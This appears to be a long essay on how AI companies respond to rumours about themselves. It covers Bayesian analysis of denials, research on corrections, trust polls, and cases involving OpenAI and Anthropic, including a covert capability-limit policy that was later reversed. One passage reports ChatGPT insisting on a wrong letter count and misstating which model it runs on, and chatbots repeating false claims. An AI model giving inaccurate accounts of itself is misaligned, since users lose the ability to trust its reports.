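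On the other hand, the experiment may understate the problem. Prike and colleagues note that their less trustworthy speakers were still fairly believable, and that corrections from a notoriously untrustworthy source might backfire more reliably. The corrections they tested were bare denials, and an agent who explained that the athlete had a torn hamstring would probably have done better.

OpenAI denying a data breach is more like the city spokesperson than the police explaining a car crash. In the break-even formula, this kind of distrust reduces the benefit to people who already know the rumour and may increase the harm to everyone else.

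### When doubting a denial makes sense

Prike and colleagues remark that people who are suspicious of a self-serving correction may be perfectly rational. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. Let *p* be the probability that a reader gives the rumour before hearing the denial. Let *a* be the chance that the company would deny the rumour if it were true, and *b* the chance that it would deny it if it were false. After the denial, the reader should put the probability at:

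*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose a reader thinks a rumour about a company is 20% likely to be true, and the company denies it. If the reader expects the company to deny 90% of true rumours and 95% of false ones, the denial lowers that probability only to about 19%. If the reader thinks the company usually admits true rumours and would deny only 10% of them, but still 95% of false ones, the same denial lowers the probability to under 3%.

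A denial can also make a reader more likely to believe a rumour. If a reader thinks the company ignores most false rumours and mainly answers the ones that frighten it, denying 40% of false rumours and 80% of true ones, then a denial raises the probability they give the rumour from 20% to 33%.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a lab makes its denials believable mostly by how it responds when a bad story is true. Each admission gives readers a reason to lower *a*. If journalists catch the lab denying something true, *a* goes up, and readers have reason to discount its later denials, including the honest ones. The formula also supports answering every claim that reaches the press, because readers can't take a denial as a sign of panic if the lab answers predictably.

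### How much the speaker matters

In *Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*, Bordia, Difonzo and colleagues ran three laboratory simulations with a rumour about an email virus. Denials with strong arguments and a calming tone somewhat reduced belief and anxiety. Source credibility made a visible difference among participants who thought the topic affected them personally.

The people who cared were the ones who noticed the source. This is slightly surprising, because the study used the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that usually treats a credible source as a shortcut for people who don't care enough to examine the argument. Perhaps people worried about their own computers want to know whether the speaker is in a position to know. If so, when OpenAI responds to a rumour that ChatGPT has leaked private conversations, its credibility would matter most to the people who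 had confided most in ChatGPT.

Fong, Guo and Rao (2021), in *Debunking Misinformation in Advertising*, found less sign that the speaker matters. Some participants saw a real social media advertisement implying that fluoride in toothpaste, aluminium in deodorant or genetically modified ingredients in food are harmful, and others saw a harmless one. Participants then read either an unrelated fact or a correction, which had the same wording whether the researchers attributed it to a regulator, the news media or a competing firm. Finally, participants chose between products in a way that revealed how much they would pay.

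The misleading advertisement cut what people would pay for fluoride by $1.37, or 42%, and a correction restored it. A correction raised what they would pay for aluminium by $1.21. Corrections from the regulator and the media generally worked better than those from the competing firm, but the differences were not statistically significant, and for genetically modified food only the competing firm's correction worked. Corrections helped most among people who had thought the ingredient harmful, which is encouraging for a lab because those are the people it most wants to reach.

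The competing firms had a commercial stake. Speed Stick, a deodorant brand whose website stresses the lack of evidence against aluminium, sells more deodorant if customers believe it. So a commercial stake doesn't have to ruin a correction. But anyone can look up research on aluminium, whereas only OpenAI can check what ChatGPT has stored. A lab's stake probably weakens its correction least when the evidence is public, as it was with the wording of OpenAI's usage policy.

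Fong and colleagues also estimated that an established company would gain more market share by launching a product without the disputed ingredient than by correcting the myth. Speed Stick did both, releasing its aluminium-free deodorant in 2020. A lab could easily do something similar, for example by advertising that its chatbot never reports users to the police for swearing, which would please customers but suggest that other chatbots do.

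### How much people trust AI companies

American labs have little public trust at home. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over at the end of 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. No other institution in the survey scored lower, with the federal government at 20% and independent experts at 43%.

Other polls found similar distrust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found in February that about six in ten were not confident in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) reported that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, though its question covered businesses in general. Johnson (2026) wrote in an October opinion article in Time, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact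 the Midterms*, that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests.

Some rumours also sound plausible before anyone has argued for them. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to make it more secure. When fake accounts complained in late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, the claim was close to what most people already expected, so *p* in the formula above started high.

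Trust in AI companies differs by country. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons say they are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's own summary, *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, is slightly more positive and adds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. But Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rising in nearly every market it tracks, and distrust almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. Across Africa, South America and Asia, net trust averaged around +50. The same denial from OpenAI might therefore persuade more people in Brazil than in Britain.

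Public trust also varies by lab. According to Morning Consult, seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States over the year. xAI fell furthest, while Google's Gemini gained six points. In its annual ranking of corporate reputations with the Harris Poll, Axios (2026) put Anthropic 15th among the 100 most visible brands. It also found that Republicans now rate OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats do, compared with a one-point gap in 2024. Half the country may come to discount OpenAI's denials on political grounds.

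Most of these polls asked whether people trust companies to act well, not whether they believe what the companies say. Someone can think OpenAI reckless and still believe it when it says it didn't make a video. A poll by the public relations firm Edelman, reported by Fortune (2025), came closer to measuring belief, finding that people trust "someone like me" about twice as much as a CEO or government leader to tell the truth about AI. The poll covered chief executives generally, and Fortune used it to advise employers on how to talk to their staff, but it is hard to see why people would trust the head of a lab more.

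Companies that people already like may have less need to be persuasive. North Carolina State University's *Study Finds Brands Are Resilient Against ‘Fake News’ on Social Media* describes a survey of 468 consumers about a false 2016 Facebook story that Coca-Cola had recalled Dasani water because of parasites. The story did not damage trust in the brand, apparently because many people suspected manipulation. Yang Cheng, one of the researchers, wondered how less established brands would fare. People who distrust AI companies might suspect the company more readily than the post.

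### Correctors who speak against their own interest

In 2010 the political scientist Adam Berinsky studied the rumour that President Obama's health care law would set up "death panels" to ration care according to people's worth to society. About 30% of Americans believed this and another 20% were unsure. *What Works* describes two of his experiments, in which some participants read only the rumour while others also read a correction. The correction quoted either experts linked to the American Medical Association and the AARP, an organisation for older people, or a Democratic politician, or a Republican one.

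The experts' correction changed some minds, but within a week the views of people who had read it were no different from those of people who had read nothing about the controversy. The Democrat's correction worked about as well as the experts'. The Republican's worked much better, among both Republicans and Democrats. Republicans stood to gain from the rumour, so a Republican who called it false was speaking against the party's interest. A week later, people who had read the Republican's words were still more likely to reject the rumour, though Berinsky adds that no overall shift in opinion lasted.

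The Democrat's correction also lowered support for the law it was meant to defend. A lab should consider that its own denial might leave belief in the rumour unchanged and make people like the product less.

It isn't obvious who could fill the Republican's role for an AI lab. A rival lab would be credible because it could profit from the rumour, but for the same reason it has little incentive to help. A campaigner against data centres would also be credible. If one of them said that a popular figure for a chatbot's water use was far too high, they would probably persuade people who would dismiss the same correction from OpenAI. Silverman's advice to quote people from the side that spread the falsehood relies on the same idea.

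If a lab paid a campaigner to correct a false claim about its systems, or even supplied the wording, readers would be right to discount the correction. The lab can instead publish enough data for critics to check the claim and reach their own conclusions.

Independent experts are the more obvious choice to correct such claims. When Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety, the trusted sources included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, so it benefits a little from this result, but independent experts also ranked far ahead of companies in Anthropic's survey.

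These polls conflict somewhat with Berinsky's results. People say they trust experts, yet the effect of his expert correction faded within a week. Perhaps people agree with an expert at the time but remember a correction better when it surprises them. The difference may not mean much, though, because the polls measured opinions about AI in the 2020s and Berinsky measured reactions to one American health rumour.

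Outside fact-checkers are also limited because they often depend on the lab for evidence. To check a forged ban notice, a journalist mostly has to ask Anthropic whether it is real. Readers may take the outlet's article as independent confirmation, but the evidence is still the company's word. A fact-checker adds more when it finds evidence the lab didn't supply. Independent evaluators with access to a model could provide such evidence about its safety.

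### The leak that was supposedly a prank

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included some of the internal source code for Claude Code, its coding assistant, in a release of the product. CNBC called this the company's "second major data blunder in under a week". Two days later people were sharing a screenshot of what looked like an Anthropic blog post, titled "We Leaked Nothing: An Exercise in Controlled Chaos". It said the company had invented both the code and the nearly 3,000 internal documents from an earlier leak as an April Fools' joke on reporters and security researchers. One Reddit user posted a longer version and asked if it was true.

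The rumour that the leak was a joke flattered Anthropic. If it was true, the company had been clever rather than careless, and the researchers who had spent a weekend on the documents looked foolish.

For *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*, Thompson (2026) asked Anthropic about it and got an answer the same day. A spokesperson said that the release had included internal source code because of a packaging problem "caused by human error". Anthropic could not deny that the leak was a prank without admitting its mistake. Even a reader who distrusts the company has good reason to believe this, because a company that cared only about its image could have kept quiet and let people think it was a joke, so *a* in the formula is very low.

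Thompson also found evidence outside the statement. Anthropic had sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright request to take the code down, and GitHub had published the request by 1 April. It would be odd for a company to demand the removal of code it had made up as bait, and a knowingly false request could expose it to legal claims. The request was public before the screenshot spread, so Anthropic can't have written it to win the argument.

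The same statement said that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials and that the incident was "not a security breach". These claims served Anthropic's interests, so the admission of error does little to make them more credible. Since copies of the code were circulating, outside researchers could at least check them for customer data.

A lab denying a rumour can often include a relevant fact that it would rather leave out. It can't usually confess to something worse than the rumour, because most rumours about labs are damaging. When OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had stopped answering legal questions, it could have said that, under the new wording, professionals shouldn't rely on the chatbot. In responding to the forged ban notice, Anthropic could have admitted that it bans thousands of accounts a day and sometimes makes mistakes. These admissions would have made the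 denials more accurate and probably more believable.

A company could abuse this technique by admitting something small to win belief for a bigger falsehood. So the admission is best treated as a reason to believe only the part of the statement that hurts the company, and the rest still needs evidence.

### Chatbots as correctors

Many people will first learn from a chatbot that a rumour about an AI company is false. In the Pew survey, 49% of American adults used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information, and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. In April, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 45% trusted it little or not at all. The question wasn't about companies, but judging by these figures, people seem more willing to believe chatbots than the firms that make them. Only 32% trusted AI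 to make unbiased decisions, and bias is the natural worry when someone asks ChatGPT about OpenAI.

Chatbots aren't reliable sources even about themselves. A model's information about itself comes mostly from its training data and its developer's instructions, and either can be outdated or incomplete. Landymore's *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (2026) describes a September 2026 video in which a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". The chatbot kept answering three, although it had spelled out the word with all four. It also said that its underlying model was GPT-6, which it called "pretty much" the smartest model around.

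The clip went viral as apparent evidence that OpenAI's new model couldn't count. An OpenAI employee then replied to Husk that the voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so here. The employee was correcting a false claim that OpenAI's product had generated about itself, so anyone who checked the correction by asking ChatGPT might have got the wrong answer again.

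The correction cleared GPT-6 of the mistake but also revealed that users' questions may go to a weaker model, which Landymore pointed out few users know. Husk asked why the system hadn't handed over the question once a user objected, and the employee called this a "good point". The exchange was better than most official denials because the employee gave a specific technical fact, replied under the original post, and didn't pretend that the product had worked well. OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by making sure that the voice mode correctly identified its own model.

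Chatbots also repeat other people's false claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online, tests leading chatbots every month, and beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that they repeated false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate had doubled in a year, after AI makers changed their chatbots to decline fewer questions and search the web. These changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions, but searching can also lead them to pages that propagandists have planted. NewsGuard chooses topics on which falsehoods are circulating, so 35% isn't the error rate on ordinary questions, and the models have changed a lot since then.

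In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots were still giving it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims then in circulation, both before and after it published its own articles about them. Users may not notice these errors, since only 20% of Americans in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

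Grok's mistake during the legal-advice rumour already suggested that a lab should publish its refutation online early. The refutation should also link to outside evidence, such as an archived policy, because a chatbot can pass on the link and users can check it without trusting the lab or the chatbot's maker.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier trial by Costello and others in which talking to an AI chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. Participants explained why they believed a theory, and the chatbot responded to those reasons. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without giving counter-evidence. This fits the difference between a refutation and a denial, and suggests that people can accept a good argument from a corrector they may not especially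 trust. Still, the conspiracy theories probably weren't about the chatbot's maker.

Rani and colleagues then tested whether such conversations teach people to judge claims for themselves. Over a month, 67 participants judged which pairs of headlines and images were real and which were AI-generated. They discussed each pair for up to nine rounds with a chatbot that could search the web, then judged new pairs without help. With the chatbot, their accuracy improved by 21% on average. Without it, their accuracy on new pairs was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes.

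The sample was small, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The experiment also favored the chatbot, because the researchers had removed the six items it misjudged in testing. Outside an experiment, people would sometimes rely on a chatbot that was wrong.

If the finding holds up, chatbots may correct one rumour about a lab well but prepare people badly for the next. A user who asks Claude whether a ban notice is real may be no better at judging a forged OpenAI document later, and may be slightly worse if they have got used to asking. A chatbot could teach while it answers, for instance by showing the user where to find the original policy before giving its verdict. The study prompted its chatbot to persuade, so it isn't clear whether one designed to teach would avoid the decline.

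## When the disputed claim is partly true or later comes true

The usual advice on answering a false claim assumes that no part of the claim is true, and the experiments behind it mostly count a response as successful if belief in the claim falls. This measure is misleading when a claim is partly true, because a flat denial that also reduces belief in the true part might score best.

Labs face partly true rumours fairly often. Since the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both answered rumours with statements that were too broad or stayed accurate for only a few weeks. The disputes were about adverts in ChatGPT, its water use, and whether Anthropic secretly makes Claude worse.

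### Adverts in ChatGPT

On 3 December 2025 a paying ChatGPT Plus subscriber posted a screenshot on X of a prompt for the American retail chain Target. ChatGPT had shown it to him while he was asking about BitLocker, which encrypts disks on Windows computers. Nigam reports in *OpenAI denies showing Ads on ChatGPT after user complaints* that the post passed half a million views. Daniel McAuley, a data scientist at OpenAI, replied that the prompt was not an advert. OpenAI had been adding partner companies' apps to ChatGPT and was testing suggestions to help people discover them.

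More senior people then responded in two different ways. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, agreed on 5 December that anything resembling an advert needs careful handling and wrote that "we fell short". TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI switched the suggestions off. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that there were "no live tests for ads" and that "any screenshots you've seen are either not real or not ads". He added that if OpenAI pursued adverts, it would take "a thoughtful approach".

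About six weeks later, on 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would begin testing ads in the United States within weeks. The tests started on 9 February for logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. By May, the company had announced plans to extend them to eight more countries, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

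Turley's statement about live tests seems to have been true. But the news site The Information had just reported that OpenAI had been exploring several advert formats, and that Altman was delaying advertising and other projects to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. If that report was right, no test was running partly because OpenAI had postponed its plans. "If we do pursue ads" was a rather coy way to describe this, though it avoided a promise that OpenAI would later have broken.

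The remark about screenshots was more misleading. The Target screenshot was genuine, and OpenAI's own staff had already explained what it showed. Turley offered forgery as one possibility, which encouraged readers to doubt users who had posted honest pictures. The full headline of Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Nick Turley denies ChatGPT ad tests* (2025) quoted him as calling the viral screenshots "not real" but left out "or not ads", which made his accurate statement false.

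Whether "not ads" is accurate also depends on what counts as an advert. A company probably means a paid placement. Many of the users who complained meant a brand name that appeared uninvited in a conversation about something else. Chen addressed their objection without conceding that these were ads. If OpenAI had published only his reply, it would have answered the complaint without leaving a denial for people to quote against it in February.

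Saying nothing would therefore have been better than Turley's sentence about screenshots. A December prebunk about fake pictures of adverts could have been worse still, because it would have been out of date by February.

The January announcement handled the same subject much better. It said "We're not launching ads yet" and gave the plan in the same sentence, and it included mock-ups, so that people could compare a later screenshot with the real design. It also separated two claims that rumours tend to run together and that a general assurance about privacy would blur. The first, that ChatGPT uses people's chats to choose adverts, is true. The February page explains that it matches adverts to the topic of the chat, past chats and past reactions to adverts. The second, that OpenAI sells people's chats, is false by OpenAI's account, which is that it never sells users' data to advertisers.

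The February page is weaker where it lists what "will always remain true", such as the independence of ChatGPT's answers from its advertisers. OpenAI can give evidence about how the product works today, but that evidence can't show that it will always work that way.

### Gallons of water per query

At an event in India later in February 2026, Altman answered a question about water. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'* reports that he dismissed claims of high water use as "totally fake". He said water had been an issue when data centres used evaporative cooling, but OpenAI had stopped using it. He said the online claim that ChatGPT used "17 gallons of water for each query" was "completely untrue, totally insane, no connection to reality".

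Altman was right about the 17 gallons, which was far too high. In June 2025 he had written on his blog that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water, or about a third of a millilitre, but he didn't explain how OpenAI had worked this out. That August Google published a similar figure for its Gemini chatbot, 0.26 millilitres for a median text prompt, and described its method. The best-known independent estimate is much higher. In 2023 a group led by Shaolei Ren at the University of California, Riverside, calculated that GPT-3 used half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on where and when it ran.

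| Source | Water per query | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Viral claim | 64 litres (17 gallons) | Unknown |
| Ren's group, for GPT-3 | 10 to 50 millilitres | Cooling and electricity generation |
| Altman, for ChatGPT | 0.32 millilitres | Not explained |
| Google, for Gemini | 0.26 millilitres | Cooling at the data centre |

Much of the gap between Ren's estimate and the companies' figures probably comes from differences in what they count and in the age of the model. Even Ren's highest figure is less than a thousandth of the viral one. Half a litre is about 17 American fluid ounces, so "17 gallons" may be a garbled memory of his estimate, though this is only a guess.

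Anyone can check that the viral figure is impossible without trusting a company. Evaporating a litre of water takes roughly 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, and nearly all of a computer's electricity ends up as heat. To evaporate 17 gallons, a single question would have to use over 40 kilowatt-hours, more than an average American home uses in a day. OpenAI could not give away that much electricity to hundreds of millions of people. By the same arithmetic, 0.34 watt-hours can evaporate only about half a millilitre, which fits Altman's figure well. This calculation would have made a decent refutation on stage, unlike "totally insane", which only denied the claim.

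Altman picked the easiest version of the complaint to answer, though. Even if each query uses little water, the whole industry could use a lot, and one data centre could take a lot from one town.

A billion queries a day at Altman's figure would need 85,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 300 American homes use. That is tiny for a product of ChatGPT's size, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* that the average predates GPT-5. Harder requests also use more energy than simple ones, so an agent that works for hours on one task must use far more than a typical question did in 2025. The figure may also leave out the water that power stations use.

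Chip factories also use a great deal of water. A January 2026 report by the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence projects that AI's water use will grow by about 30 trillion litres by 2050. Chip manufacturing would account for more than four fifths of that growth, rising from about 4.1 trillion litres a year to 29.3 trillion. Xylem sells water equipment, so it has a reason to make the problem sound large. Even if the projection is too high, a better cooling system at OpenAI does not reduce the water used in chip factories.

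The change in cooling is also narrower than it sounded. According to the same report, 56% of the world's data centres still use evaporative cooling in some form. OpenAI's complex in Abilene, Texas, will recirculate its water in a closed loop, but the city has to supply 8 million gallons to fill it. At Altman's rate, that would cover about 94 billion queries, so the amount per query is tiny. Other numbers would be more useful to people in Abilene, for example how often the loop needs topping up and how much water the site will draw in a dry summer.

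A few moments later Altman did better on electricity. He called concern about AI's total energy use "fair", because the world now uses so much AI, and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power. The same distinction between one query and the total applies directly to water, because generating electricity uses water. The Xylem report estimates that generating electricity for data centres will use around 22 trillion litres of water a year by 2050.

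It is accurate to say that a question to ChatGPT doesn't use gallons of water, but not that the water issue is fake. Someone who believed both claims would have replaced a mistaken belief about single queries with one about the industry, and might dismiss a neighbour's reasonable question about the local reservoir.

### Complaints that Claude had got worse

Users have long suspected that AI companies quietly weaken their models after launch, usually to save money. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports such complaints about several versions of GPT-4. The article gives some innocent explanations. People expect more of a model as they get used to it, and its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

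In August 2025 there were many such complaints about Claude. On 9 September Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had found two bugs and that it would "never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) took this denial as an answer to accusations of cutting costs.

Eight days later Anthropic published a longer account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One bug had sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and about 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users had been right that Claude was worse, though if Anthropic's account is correct,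 they were wrong about the cause.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, and the company credited users' reports with helping to isolate the bugs. If it had treated "Claude is getting dumber" as misinformation and publicly denied it, it would have rejected its best evidence of the problem.

In the postmortem, Anthropic also worded the denial more carefully. It said it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", dropping the earlier phrase "or other factors".

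The complaints came back in the spring of 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and argued that the tool had become unfit for complex engineering. Others accused Anthropic of "nerfing" Claude, or deliberately weakening it, to save scarce computing power. Some of their evidence was poor. A widely shared post said that Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% on a benchmark, but VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports that the earlier run had covered six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%.

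Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered the charge of secret nerfing with "This is false." He then explained that Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default "effort", roughly how long the model thinks before acting, because users had complained that it used too many tokens (the units of text that count towards their usage limits). Anthropic had announced the change in a pop-up and in the list of updates, but some critics still felt that it hadn't drawn enough attention to it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

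According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude whether Anthropic had downgraded it. Claude replied that Anthropic had made "real configuration changes" that reduced the default depth of thinking, but that the most extreme talk of secret nerfing overstated what had happened. Claude has no inside knowledge of the company's decisions, but its reply separated the true part of the rumour from the false part better than "This is false" would have.

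On 23 April Anthropic acknowledged in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that answers had got worse for some users, and gave three causes. It had lowered the default effort setting, a change it called "the wrong tradeoff" and had already reversed. A bug had made Claude lose track of its earlier reasoning in some sessions. An instruction to keep answers short had cut performance by 3% on one test. Apart from the bug, these changes were deliberate, but Anthropic says it did not mean any of them to make Claude worse.

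Outsiders can't tell why Anthropic lowered the effort setting. The company said it wanted to reduce long waits, but a lower setting also makes the model cheaper to run. In late March it had openly tightened usage limits at peak hours because of growing demand, which makes a money-saving motive plausible but doesn't prove it. Anthropic probably also regrets the sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models" in its April post.

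### The limits Anthropic did hide

Less than seven weeks later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quotes the passage that caused the trouble. Safeguards would make Fable 5 less effective on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. For cybersecurity and biology requests, the product notified users that it was switching to an older model. The safeguards for AI development would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but with its abilities reduced, for instance by changing the prompt or the model's internal calculations.

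Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it was worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, and noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

The reaction was furious, including from some people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" gave a large boost to the argument that safety talk is hype to justify monopolies, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. David Sacks had made much the same charge against Anthropic the previous October, and Amodei had not anticipated anything like this in his long rebuttal.

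Anthropic reversed its decision within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. Flagged requests now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and software that calls the model directly gets a reason for the refusal. On its developer account, quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to build, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. This argument has some merit, and Anthropic warned that users might now see more false alarms. But a researcher who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may waste a week on it instead of going elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

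The Fable 5 disclosure did not confirm the rumours that Anthropic had been throttling Claude to cut costs. Those rumours were about ordinary customers, while the hidden limits affected a small share of traffic and had to do with rival AI development. Making answers worse in this way also doesn't necessarily save computing power.

By June, however, the April sentence was false as a general statement. It may have been true when it was published, since we don't know when Anthropic decided on the hidden limits. Anthropic may also have meant only that it doesn't degrade models to cope with demand, but readers had no way to guess at an unstated exception. The September status notice would have been false too, because "other factors" covers almost anything. The narrower wording in the September postmortem remained accurate, because nothing disclosed in June concerned demand, time of day or server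 load. That wording is worth a few extra words because the company will need people to believe it about the next rumour.

"Secret" was only half right, because Anthropic had published the policy but hidden each use of it. Some of the coverage also got the mechanism wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 had been silently switching to a less capable model, although the original card had said it would not. That error made the old arrangement sound more like the new one, and a company has little to gain from correcting it. The current *System Card* (2026) records the change in its list of revisions, and a late section still mentions that the first version altered Claude's capabilities while it ran. The safeguards section no longer includes the 0.03% estimate, so readers who want to check it have to rely on people like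 Willison who copied the old text.

Outsiders would have had great difficulty finding the limits. Customers usually see only the text that a model returns, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains in a study of companies that might secretly swap in a cheaper model. Detection methods have since improved, and *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test that caught a swap affecting 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the Fable limits affected 0.03% of requests, a share more than 300 times smaller, so a random sample of 200 requests would contain 0.06 weakened answers on average. The limits also weakened a model without replacing it, which is a different change to detect. Somebody who asked only about training large models would have run into the limits much more often, but might still have put the bad answers down to chance.

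Prebunking is awkward when a claim may later come true. The rumour that "they have secretly made Claude worse" comes back every few months, and recurring rumours are normally the best candidates for a warning in advance. But if Anthropic had spent the spring teaching customers to dismiss this one, it would have been teaching them to dismiss something it was about to do.

### Denying only the false part

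These cases suggest that when a claim is partly true, or may become true, the lab should deny only the false part, say what is true, and say what may change. The table applies this rule to three of the statements above. The first row assumes that The Information was right about OpenAI's plans.

| What the company said | What it could have said |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025: the screenshots are "either not real or not ads" | The Target screenshot is real. It shows an app suggestion, and we have switched those off. We are not testing adverts now. We have looked at them, and we will announce any test before it starts. |
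| Altman, February 2026: claims of high water use are "totally fake" | A typical question uses less than a millilitre of cooling water, not gallons. That leaves out power stations and chip factories, and longer tasks use more. A new data centre can still matter to the town that supplies it. |
| Anthropic, April 2026: "We never intentionally degrade our models" | We don't make Claude worse to cope with demand. We did lower Claude Code's default effort in March, and that was a mistake. We may limit some uses for safety reasons, and we will tell you when we do. |

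The longer versions are less satisfying to write and much easier to misquote. A reporter could turn the first into "OpenAI admits it is considering ads", which would be accurate but unwelcome to the company. The longer versions may also reduce belief less. In the online experiment, a direct rebuttal significantly reduced belief and an apparently two-sided one did not. But when a claim is half true, a rebuttal that reduces belief less could still leave people better informed.

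The hardest part for a company is saying what may change, because plans are often commercially sensitive and some are never carried out. If a lab adds "this may change" only when it has a plan, the phrase reveals the plan, just as denying only false rumours reveals which ones are true. Adding the phrase to every statement avoids this, but people then stop paying attention to it.

A lab can avoid much of this by promising to tell users about changes instead of promising not to make them. It can commit to telling users before or when it shows adverts or restricts a model, without saying whether it ever will. OpenAI gave 24 days' notice of its advert tests. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic told users of the new visible safeguards that "You will see this every time it happens". Anthropic can keep that promise however often it changes the safeguards, although a second hidden limit would be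 much harder to explain than the first.

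## What the prebunking trials measured

Most prebunking trials measure whether people can name a manipulation technique soon after watching a short video about it. Viewers usually do slightly better than people who haven't seen the video. There is less evidence that viewers believe fewer false claims, and two trials that measured what people share on a real platform found no change.

### The YouTube advertisements

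Roozenbeek and colleagues tested their five videos in online experiments before putting any on YouTube. In each experiment, about a thousand Americans watched either a prebunking video or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Some posts used the technique from the prebunking video, and others covered the same subject without it. The table shows how much better the prebunked group told the two kinds apart, in standard deviations.

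| Video | Spotting the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The three smallest effects were not statistically significant. Averaged over the five videos, the effect was 0.50 for spotting the technique, 0.21 for trust and 0.17 for sharing. "Sharing" here means only that participants said they would share a post.

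The team then ran the emotional-language and false-dichotomy videos as YouTube advertisements in the United States, where about 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers a headline and asked which technique it used, if any. One headline said that people are either part of the solution or part of the problem. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos.

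Recognition rose by about 5%, an effect of 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two percentages. The researchers had said in advance that 0.10 was the smallest effect they would care about, so the result fell just short. The false-dichotomy video had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

An *h* of 0.09 means at most 4.5 extra correct answers per 100 people. At about five cents a view, each extra correct answer cost at least $1.10, which is cheap if the skill lasts and rather expensive if it fades within days.

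The comparison also slightly favours the videos, because people could skip the advertisement. The treatment group included only those who kept watching, while the control group presumably included many who would have skipped. The effect is small enough that some of it may come from this difference.

### Three videos in twelve countries

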